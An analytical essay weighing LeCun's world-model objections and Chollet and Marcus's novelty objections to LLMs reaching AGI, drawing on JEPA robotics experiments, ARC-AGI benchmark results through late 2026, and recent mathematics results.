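LeCun thinks human-level intelligence requires a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. He objects to LLMs because he thinks training on text would not produce a good one, even with unlimited text and computing power. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a system that takes the current state and an action, and gives probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward. The idea dates back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them.

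LeCun's case rests on three premises:

1. Text carries too little information about the physical world.
2. Learning to predict tokens does not teach a system to plan.
3. A system that writes its answer token by token accumulates errors, so long answers go wrong.

LeCun concludes that AGI needs a different learning principle, which is claim (c). In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, he called the industry's expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", and he has raised about a billion dollars for his company, AMI Labs, to build the alternative. He does see uses for LLMs, and told *Wired* that they were becoming really good at writing code, according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Someone who defines AGI by desk work can accept his premise about text and still expect LLMs to reach AGI, but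 his premises about planning and errors would apply to desk work too.

### What text leaves out

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He supported this in earlier talks by estimating that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the optic nerves, at about two megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. He estimated about the same amount for the training text of a large LLM, at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three or four bytes each.

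But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. The eye sends nearly the same data from one moment to the next, while text is condensed. Children who are blind from birth also come to understand the physical world, with far less data. LeCun's own research suggests that quantity isn't the main factor. His team at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet a robot using it usually failed to pick up a box. If a child does better with less data, it is probably because the child learns in a better way, or learns by touching and moving things. Either explanation would still support LeCun's conclusion, even though the byte count doesn't.

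Most leading LLMs also learn from images, so the premise applies in full only to models that never see a picture.

### Whether predicting tokens produces a world model

In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule about numbers of offspring led to great complexity. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) goes further and argues that LLMs are already world models of a very restricted kind. It formally defines the state as the text so far, the only possible action as adding a token, and the next state as the longer text. World models can generally have any kind of state and action, so LLMs are a special case.

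This is true by definition but proves little, since a program that typed random letters would fit the same description. The more important question is whether the network keeps track of the situation that the text is about. Dubois's best evidence that it does comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The researchers then fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, and it was right more than 99% of the time. Other researchers found similar traces of the board in models trained on chess moves, and traces of geography and calendar time in Meta's Llama 2. Training led the network to track the board because doing so helps it predict the next move. Dubois concludes that LeCun confuses the tokens, which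 are only the network's inputs and outputs, with what the network represents inside.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether LLMs can predict the results of actions. They used five environments in which both actions and results are text, such as "open the drawer" followed by a list of what is in it. They fine-tuned small open models on tens of thousands of recorded sessions and compared them with much larger commercial models that saw only three examples. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the real result exactly. In four of the environments, they also let AI agents complete whole tasks in the LLM's simulation, then replayed the same actions in the actual environment.

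| Environment | Best commercial model, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Success of replayed actions, relative to acting in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

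More data helped, but how much depended on the environment. In the first three, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 sessions. In the shop it kept rising to about 70,000, and with the software tools it was still rising at 160,000. The shop was harder to simulate over many steps because a search can return almost anything. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for agents running on GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

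The simulations also helped somewhat with planning. In the shop, a purchase ends the session and can't be undone, so Li and colleagues let each agent simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the predicted outcome was good. With at most two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%. Allowing more checks did not reliably improve the results further.

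These results contradict the strong form of LeCun's second premise, because a model trained to predict tokens learned to predict the outcomes of actions. However, it needed training data about actions and their outcomes, so the results support claim (b) rather than the view that pretraining alone is enough. The environments are also simple in the respect that LeCun cares about most, since a drawer in ALFWorld, for example, can only be open or closed and cannot stick.

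A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues is less encouraging. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) recounts that the models gave sensible routes but did badly when they had to take a detour. Closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. When Vafa's team reconstructed the map implied by the models' directions, it included streets that do not exist.

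The Othello-GPT and taxi results are compatible because they come from different tests. A probe can show that a network contains information about the situation, while a detour shows whether the network can use what it has learned in a case that training didn't cover. The range of cases in the training data seems to matter a great deal. Vafa's team found that models trained on random routes formed better maps than those trained on efficient ones. When Li and colleagues simulated science experiments with a model trained only on GPT-4o's sessions, the ratio for a weaker agent, GPT-4o mini, was 0.49. Training on sessions from several agents raised it to 0.81. Some of the failure therefore comes from narrow data rather than from token prediction itself.

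The taxi models were also small networks trained only on taxi directions. A current LLM can look at a map, run a route-finding program or write down the state of a problem, as GPT-6 Astra did in symbolic notes in ARC-AGI-3. But the study is still a good reason not to infer a sound world model from correct answers on familiar tasks.

### The arithmetic of accumulated errors

LeCun's argument about errors treats each token like a step in a task that a single mistake ruins, using a formula that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes from his slides. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

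P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 99.9% chance of being right and errors are never corrected, a 1,000-token answer will be entirely right only about 37% of the time.

| Chance that each token is right | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even if the formula is right, it sets no fixed limit on how long a reliable answer can be. A model that makes errors a tenth as often can write answers ten times as long with the same reliability.

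The bigger problem is the argument's assumptions, one of which is that errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption when he made the argument in an interview. Suppose instead that errors cluster, so that one 1,000-token answer in ten contains ten errors and the other nine contain none. The average error rate is still one per 1,000 tokens, but 90% of the answers are entirely correct, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Clustering is likely in practice, because an answer based on a misreading of the question will contain many related mistakes, while one based on a correct reading may contain none.

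A model can also repair its errors. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice and correct it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.01 at each token. The chance that it is wrong then settles at 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%, however long it writes. Even without recovery, a checker that recognises correct answers helps. If each attempt succeeds 37% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts will include at least one correct answer for the checker to pick out about 90% of the time.

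Miranda (2026) argues in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra of LeCun's formula is fine, and that the question is whether it describes the systems people actually run. For reasoning models it mostly doesn't. The formula implies that longer answers should be less reliable, yet OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy rising as the model spent more computation, and so wrote more, on each question. The formula still applies when a mistake can't be detected or can't be undone. Both cases are common in the physical world, where a robot can't undo dropping a glass, for example.

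### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. An LLM can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. A network that has to produce the frame itself must also guess at details that are impossible to predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts a summary of the frame instead. The version for robots works in five steps:

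1. **Encode.** A network called the encoder, E, turns the current camera image x(t) into a set of numbers, its encoding.
2. **Predict.** A second network, the predictor P, takes this encoding and an action a(t), such as moving the arm four centimetres to the left, and predicts the encoding of the next image.
3. **Compare.** The encoder processes the image that really came next, and training reduces the difference between the two encodings. *ActField* (2026) gives the general form, which in simplified notation is: loss = distance between P(E(x(t)), a(t)) and E(x(t+1)).
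4. **Prevent collapse.** If the encoder gave every image the same encoding, prediction would be perfect and useless. Training has to rule this out.
5. **Plan.** The user supplies a picture of the goal. A search program tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted final encoding is closest to that of the goal.

Researchers prevent collapse in several ways. V-JEPA 2 produces the target encodings with a slowly changing average of the encoder's past weights, and training adjusts the prediction to fit the target but not the reverse. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also trains its system to work out which action came between two successive encodings, which would be impossible if all encodings were the same. A further training signal ties the encodings to the robot's actual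 position and motion. The system succeeded in 87% to 100% of trials on three standard planning tests.

The planning step doesn't need a reward or examples of the task, so in principle the same system can pursue any goal that someone can photograph. But to look several steps ahead, it feeds its predictions back into the predictor, just as an LLM feeds back its own tokens. JEPAs therefore accumulate errors too, and *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the system's limitations. To limit these errors, the system executes only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Real search results similarly kept the simulation of Li and colleagues' online shop from drifting. LeCun's third premise is thus no reason to prefer a JEPA to an LLM.

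### V-JEPA 2 and its comparison with a video generator

Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. First, an encoder with up to a billion parameters learned from internet video by predicting the encodings of hidden parts of each clip, with no information about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with records of its movements.

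The V-JEPA 2 team tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm reached the target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials on the same two pick-and-place tasks. The team helped V-JEPA 2, however, by giving it two intermediate pictures as well as the final goal for pick-and-place, and by trying various camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

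In one laboratory, Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia that they had adapted to the robot. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many options. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, treats the difference in speed as an advantage of predicting encodings. But part of the difference is due to size, because Cosmos had 7 billion parameters, far more than V-JEPA 2's predictor. Assran and colleagues believed they were the first to control a robot with Cosmos, so others may get better results from it.

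Danijar Hafner, who led work on a Google DeepMind system called Dreamer 4, doubts that a world model should compress reality as much as LeCun wants. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing the video game *Minecraft*, then practised inside its own model of the game until it could mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. Hafner told the interviewer quoted by 蒋 that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but can still predict in an abstract space. If so, the choice LeCun poses between pixels and abstraction is less stark than it looks. Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPAs with LeCun, said in the same article that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether an abstraction has kept the information needed for planning.

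### JEPA robots in 2026

*RoboJEPA*, which Meta published in October 2026, is the largest test so far (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). It kept a newer V-JEPA encoder fixed and trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on top of it. The data covered 12 kinds of robot and included 6,692 hours of recorded actions, over a hundred times as much as was used to train V-JEPA 2.

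Prediction error fell smoothly with computation, and a formula fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the error of the two larger ones. In a simulated kitchen, abilities appeared in a regular order as training increased: moving the arm to a position took about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, moving while holding an object about 3 × 10^20, getting around an obstacle about 10^21, and pushing an object to a target about 10^22. Accumulated errors strongly affected results on the obstacle task. When the predictor was trained to predict only two steps ahead, larger models were often no better than smaller ones. After a final stage of training in which it predicted ten steps ahead, using its own predictions as input, success rose steadily with computation.

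Zholus and colleagues compared RoboJEPA with two vision-language-action models on a real robot arm. Developers make vision-language-action models by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it to output robot movements, so they are extended LLMs in the sense of claim (b).

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
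| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA did better at grasping and lifting, while the language-based models did better at the hardest task. Zholus and colleagues warn that these results are not directly comparable, because the models received their goals in different forms and learned from different data. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data. The 27% also isn't directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's success rates, since RoboJEPA received only a picture of the final goal. The results in the table don't show that either approach has a decisive lead.

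Supporters of JEPA can point out that JEPAs have been trained with relatively little computation. The largest RoboJEPA predictor, not counting the encoder, used just under 10^23 operations, about a sixth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. But more computation alone may not help much, because the fitted curves suggest that the models are already close to the lowest error they can reach on the present data. Zholus and colleagues expect that further progress will require more varied recordings of robots. Others are working on planning over longer periods. *H-JEPA* (2026), for example, stacks several JEPAs that predict at increasingly coarse time scales, so that the upper ones can plan in large steps.

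### Intermediate methods between LLMs and JEPA

Dubois sees a continuous path from LLMs to JEPAs, with the shortage of robot data as the main obstacle. He places several methods that researchers have already tried between the two. A network can predict several tokens at once, which improved results on one programming test by 15%. It can also predict a summary of the text to come, or its own next internal state. These methods can all use internet text, but a JEPA that learns from actions needs recordings of what happened before and after each action. Dubois puts the supply of these at only about 10^9 samples.

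The drop may be less steep than he suggests. V-JEPA 2 learned most of what it knew from ordinary video and needed only 62 hours with recorded actions, although RoboJEPA's limits show that a small amount of such data isn't enough. Dubois is more convincing when he says the two approaches differ by degree. Assran and colleagues themselves connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to an LLM, and the combination achieved the best results for its size on several video question-answering tests. If a system of that kind reached AGI, both sides could claim they had been right. But the fact that intermediate methods exist doesn't show that an LLM can be turned into the other kind of system in small steps, or that this would be cheaper than starting from video.

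Some researchers who share LeCun's interest in world models don't think these models will be enough either. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum told the interviewer quoted by 蒋 that human reasoning also involves layers of cause and effect and models of other people's minds. He doubts that larger world models alone would reproduce this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that people use "world model" as a label for whatever today's AI lacks.

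### Robots and self-driving cars in late 2026

LeCun's most persuasive evidence is that AI performs much better on digital tasks than on physical ones. AI systems were proving new theorems in 2026, but that October Meta's best JEPA model still failed to grasp an object a third of the time, even with a fixed arm in a laboratory. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) reported in February that no robots could yet do household chores reliably.

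Self-driving cars have got further. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, though only within defined service areas. This weakens any claim that machines can't cope with traffic, but it doesn't answer LeCun's complaint that they need vastly more practice than a teenager. According to Zholus and colleagues, the British company Wayve has built world models with billions of parameters, which generate video to simulate driving and test its systems.

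Yang has a different explanation for why AI performs better on a computer than in a kitchen. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman results in games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can make millions of attempts quickly and at almost no expense. A robot has to make each attempt in real time, with hardware that breaks. Yang therefore blames slow and expensive practice, rather than the transformer or the learning method. Yang still proposes a world model, in which an agent could practise quickly and without breaking hardware before it acts in reality. LeCun and Yang agree that robots need world models, but Yang's explanation gives no reason to abandon LLMs, which could be the agents that practise inside them.

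The slow progress of robots is consistent with both explanations. A fairer test would be to give a JEPA and a vision-language-action model the same robot recordings and the same goals, and compare how much practice each needs to learn a new chore. Zholus and colleagues' experiment is the closest to this so far, and which approach did better depended on the task.

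## The argument that language models cannot handle what is new to them

LeCun's objection is mainly about the physical world, but François Chollet and Gary Marcus raise one that would apply even to an AI that worked only on a computer. They hold that LLMs reuse patterns from their training data and fail when a task doesn't fit them. People cope with such tasks because they can work out a rule and apply it to cases unlike any they have seen. Chollet and Marcus conclude that AI needs a component that handles rules explicitly. Chollet favours program search, in which a system looks for a short program that reproduces the examples at hand, while Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

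Marcus illustrated this argument in the late 1990s by training a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he then gave it odd numbers, it still put a 0 at the end. A person who sees a few such examples assumes that the output always equals the input. The network had learned each digit separately, and the last digit in its training examples was never 1. Today's LLMs copy numbers easily, so the dispute is now about whether they have the same weakness on harder tasks.

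### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes the objection precise. In simplified notation, his full definition of intelligence is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

Here w is the value of being good at the task. C is one possible course of training that leads to sufficient skill, p(C) is its probability, and the sum runs over all such courses. GD, the generalisation difficulty, measures how much one would have to add to the shortest program that does well on the training examples to make it solve the whole task, as a share of the length of the shortest full solution. GD is 0 if that program already solves the whole task, and close to 1 if it is almost no help beyond the training examples. P is the system's relevant prior knowledge, and E is its relevant experience.

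Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The ARC-AGI tests approximate them. The tests use only basic concepts, such as objects and symmetry, to keep P small and similar for everyone. They give few examples, which limits E, and make every task different, which keeps GD high.

This works well for people but less well for LLMs, because nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on. A model trained on a million similar puzzles has a large P, so solving one more would count for little under Chollet's formula. But its test score would look the same as that of a model that solved the puzzle without having been trained on any like it.

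### The first two versions of the test

In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must infer how the first grid in each pair becomes the second and apply the same change to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on the third version, the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs without reasoning training did poorly and still do. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights to each task before answering. That December OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation.

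ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC Prize (2025) reported at launch that LLMs without reasoning training scored 0% and reasoning systems scored only in the single digits. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's competition with 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access.

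The foundation concluded from this history that reasoning models, unlike plain LLMs, have some real ability to deal with novelty. But it suspects that developers, on purpose or not, trained them on so many similar puzzles that the new ones were no longer very new. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

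The foundation's report therefore makes a narrower claim than Marcus and Chollet first did. It says that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. It adds that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025 a team at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which critics of LLMs cited widely. The team used puzzles whose size can increase while their rules stay the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

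Reasoning models did better than ordinary LLMs on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the solution method hardly helped. Marcus took these results as strong support for his view that LLMs do not reliably follow rules.

Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, with the model Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that 15 disks take 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write down. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models lost points for not solving them. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the moves rather than a full list, they succeeded. He later said he had meant the reply partly as a joke and it contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was correct.

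A Spanish team repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles. One model solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers, but models still made mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. Eight disks take only 255 moves, so a lack of room for the answer does not explain the mistakes. Apple's team had found a real fault, though mostly in carrying out a long procedure without slips, since a model that can write a correct program for any number of disks has the rule. The study also covered only models of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

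### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying, then use what they have learned on later levels, which combine the rules in harder ways. The designers compared each game with earlier ones to make sure that solving one gave little help with another. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder, and the foundation deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

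The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person solves them all.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs:

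level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%, though the foundation stops models at five times the baseline to save money. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third, so a model that matched the baseline on the first level of every such game but finished no others would score 6.7%.

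The score counts only actions that affect the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can therefore reason for any length of time without penalty. In Chollet's terms, the score is a good measure of E, the experience a system needs within the game, but it doesn't measure P, the system's priors, or how much computation its reasoning takes.

### From below 1% to 100%

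The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's April 2026 report used a slightly different formula and put Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%. Either way, the models had hardly got past the easy opening levels.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings from that spring. The models often noticed what an action did but couldn't turn it into a rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one key rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but never combined the two to paint the target. Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. They often learned nothing from winning a level. Opus finished the first level of one game with a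 wrong theory that happened to work, kept it, and got stuck on the second. Chollet and Marcus had predicted that LLMs would fail in much this way.

This changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In his AI newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the score scandalously good for an AI and scandalously bad compared with humans, who he said reliably score above 90%. His figure for humans is probably much too high. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the ARC Prize Foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

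On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in the provider adapter, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Anthropic and Google caught up within weeks, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%. The standard scores for these later models come from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) article on the foundation's results for the year.

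| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores make the change look more sudden than it was, because the formula squares efficiency and gives little weight to early levels. The change was still very large, though so far it has been mostly confined to the biggest models. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so success on the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success on the games.

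At its highest reasoning setting, in the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, and had thought that even an AI that solved a game would need much more trial and error than a person. It now says that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs fail whenever a task departs from their training, unless OpenAI trained Astra on a great many similar games. The hidden games are meant to keep such training from helping much. But OpenAI has published little about how Astra works, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, so nobody outside the company can tell how large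 Astra's P was.

### What the choice of harness changes

The standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its visible answer. The provider adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses older parts of a long session so that they still fit into the context window. The human testers in San Francisco could remember their own thoughts, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions they played under.

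Astra's other scores suggest that this loss of memory was its main problem. The foundation ran it at six levels of reasoning effort, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapter. For games it solved in both, Astra used about half as many tokens in the adapter, presumably because it did not have to work things out again.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that the 99.9% score depended on a proprietary layer of software that rivals can't use. The criticism would be serious if the software contained hints about the games, but the provider adapter contains no strategy for playing. The foundation had seen how much hints can raise scores. A harness that researchers at Duke University built around three of the public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left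 it at 0% on a third. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said in the summer that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer of a company can use. The effect isn't unique to OpenAI, since Google's and Anthropic's models also gained a great deal from their own companies' settings.

The foundation still thinks that a future AGI should succeed in the standard harness, and no model had done so by early December. The adapter preserves a model's reasoning within a game, but it doesn't change the weights or give the model lasting memory. Whether AGI needs weights that change is a separate argument.

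Novelty may not be the only reason for the low scores in the spring. Human testers saw each frame as a picture, whereas the models received it as text representing 4,096 cells. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation disagrees and cites the Duke experiment, in which the same model succeeded through the same text interface. That is weak evidence, because the Duke harness let the model write code to pick out what mattered in the frames, and this code could have made up for poor perception. If perception was a large part of the problem, the early scores exaggerated how badly LLMs cope with new rules.

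### Why the foundation does not call Astra AGI

Greg Brockman said at Astra's launch that he personally believed AGI had been reached, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said three days later that it had arrived, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Marcus replied that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

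The ARC Prize Foundation calls Astra a step change in what leading models can do, but denies that it is AGI. When it launched the test, the foundation said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and always respond to an action in the same way, and each has a fixed goal that somebody chose. Real work is messier, and often nobody has decided what would count as success. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of moving the goalposts, since passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet also said in the spring that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI. By his own standard, LLMs with reasoning training have made real progress toward it.

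Astra is also efficient only in its use of actions. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. People would still be far ahead on a measure that counted computation as well as experience.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

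### Two results in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a more direct test of the claim that LLMs only recombine what they have read, because there are no published solutions to copy.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. With a suitable square grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

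The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that take several numbers and return equally many, each calculated by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output, since no map can then recover the input. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

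If "recombining" means retrieving an answer or slightly varying one, these results refute the claim. Mathematicians had published no disproof of either conjecture in about eighty years of trying. Tao's remark also counts against the idea that the model merely tried enormous numbers of candidates. Both results may still combine known ideas, but so does most human mathematics. If "recombining" is that broad, the claim no longer identifies anything that people can do and LLMs can't.

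The narrower claim in the foundation's report is easier to defend. Mathematics meets both of its conditions, since LLMs are trained on a vast amount of it and an argument is either valid or not. In May, when OpenAI's internal model disproved Erdős's conjecture, the company's best public model was still scoring below 1% on games that ordinary people can work out in minutes. This gap would be expected if handling novelty depended on knowledge of the field. Astra then did well on games designed to require almost no knowledge, which is harder to reconcile with the foundation's claim.

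The question of who chooses the problems and concepts remains. Erdős and earlier mathematicians had stated both conjectures exactly before the models settled them. According to Faisal, the foundation says that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them, and cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It is less clear whether an LLM could invent a fruitful new concept in a field without such formal problems.

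### Whether these systems are the hybrids Marcus called for

Marcus thinks recent progress proves him right. In a November 2026 interview, discussed in Infobae's *La gran mentira de la IA* (2026), he said that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming while telling the public that they only make the models bigger. He says they hide this out of pride and because a simple story attracts more money. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant Claude Code, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around the basic loop between the model and its tools.

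The systems contain a great deal of symbolic software, and ARC Prize also describes leading AI as increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic. But the number of lines of code doesn't show where the competence comes from. Infobae explains that older expert systems stored a specialist's knowledge in rules, whereas a harness manages permissions, tools and memory and contains no knowledge of the subject. A rough comparison using the ARC-AGI-3 results attributes most of the improvement to the model. In the standard harness, replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra raised the score from 0.43% to 62.7%. Replacing the standard harness with the provider adapter then raised it to 99.9%.

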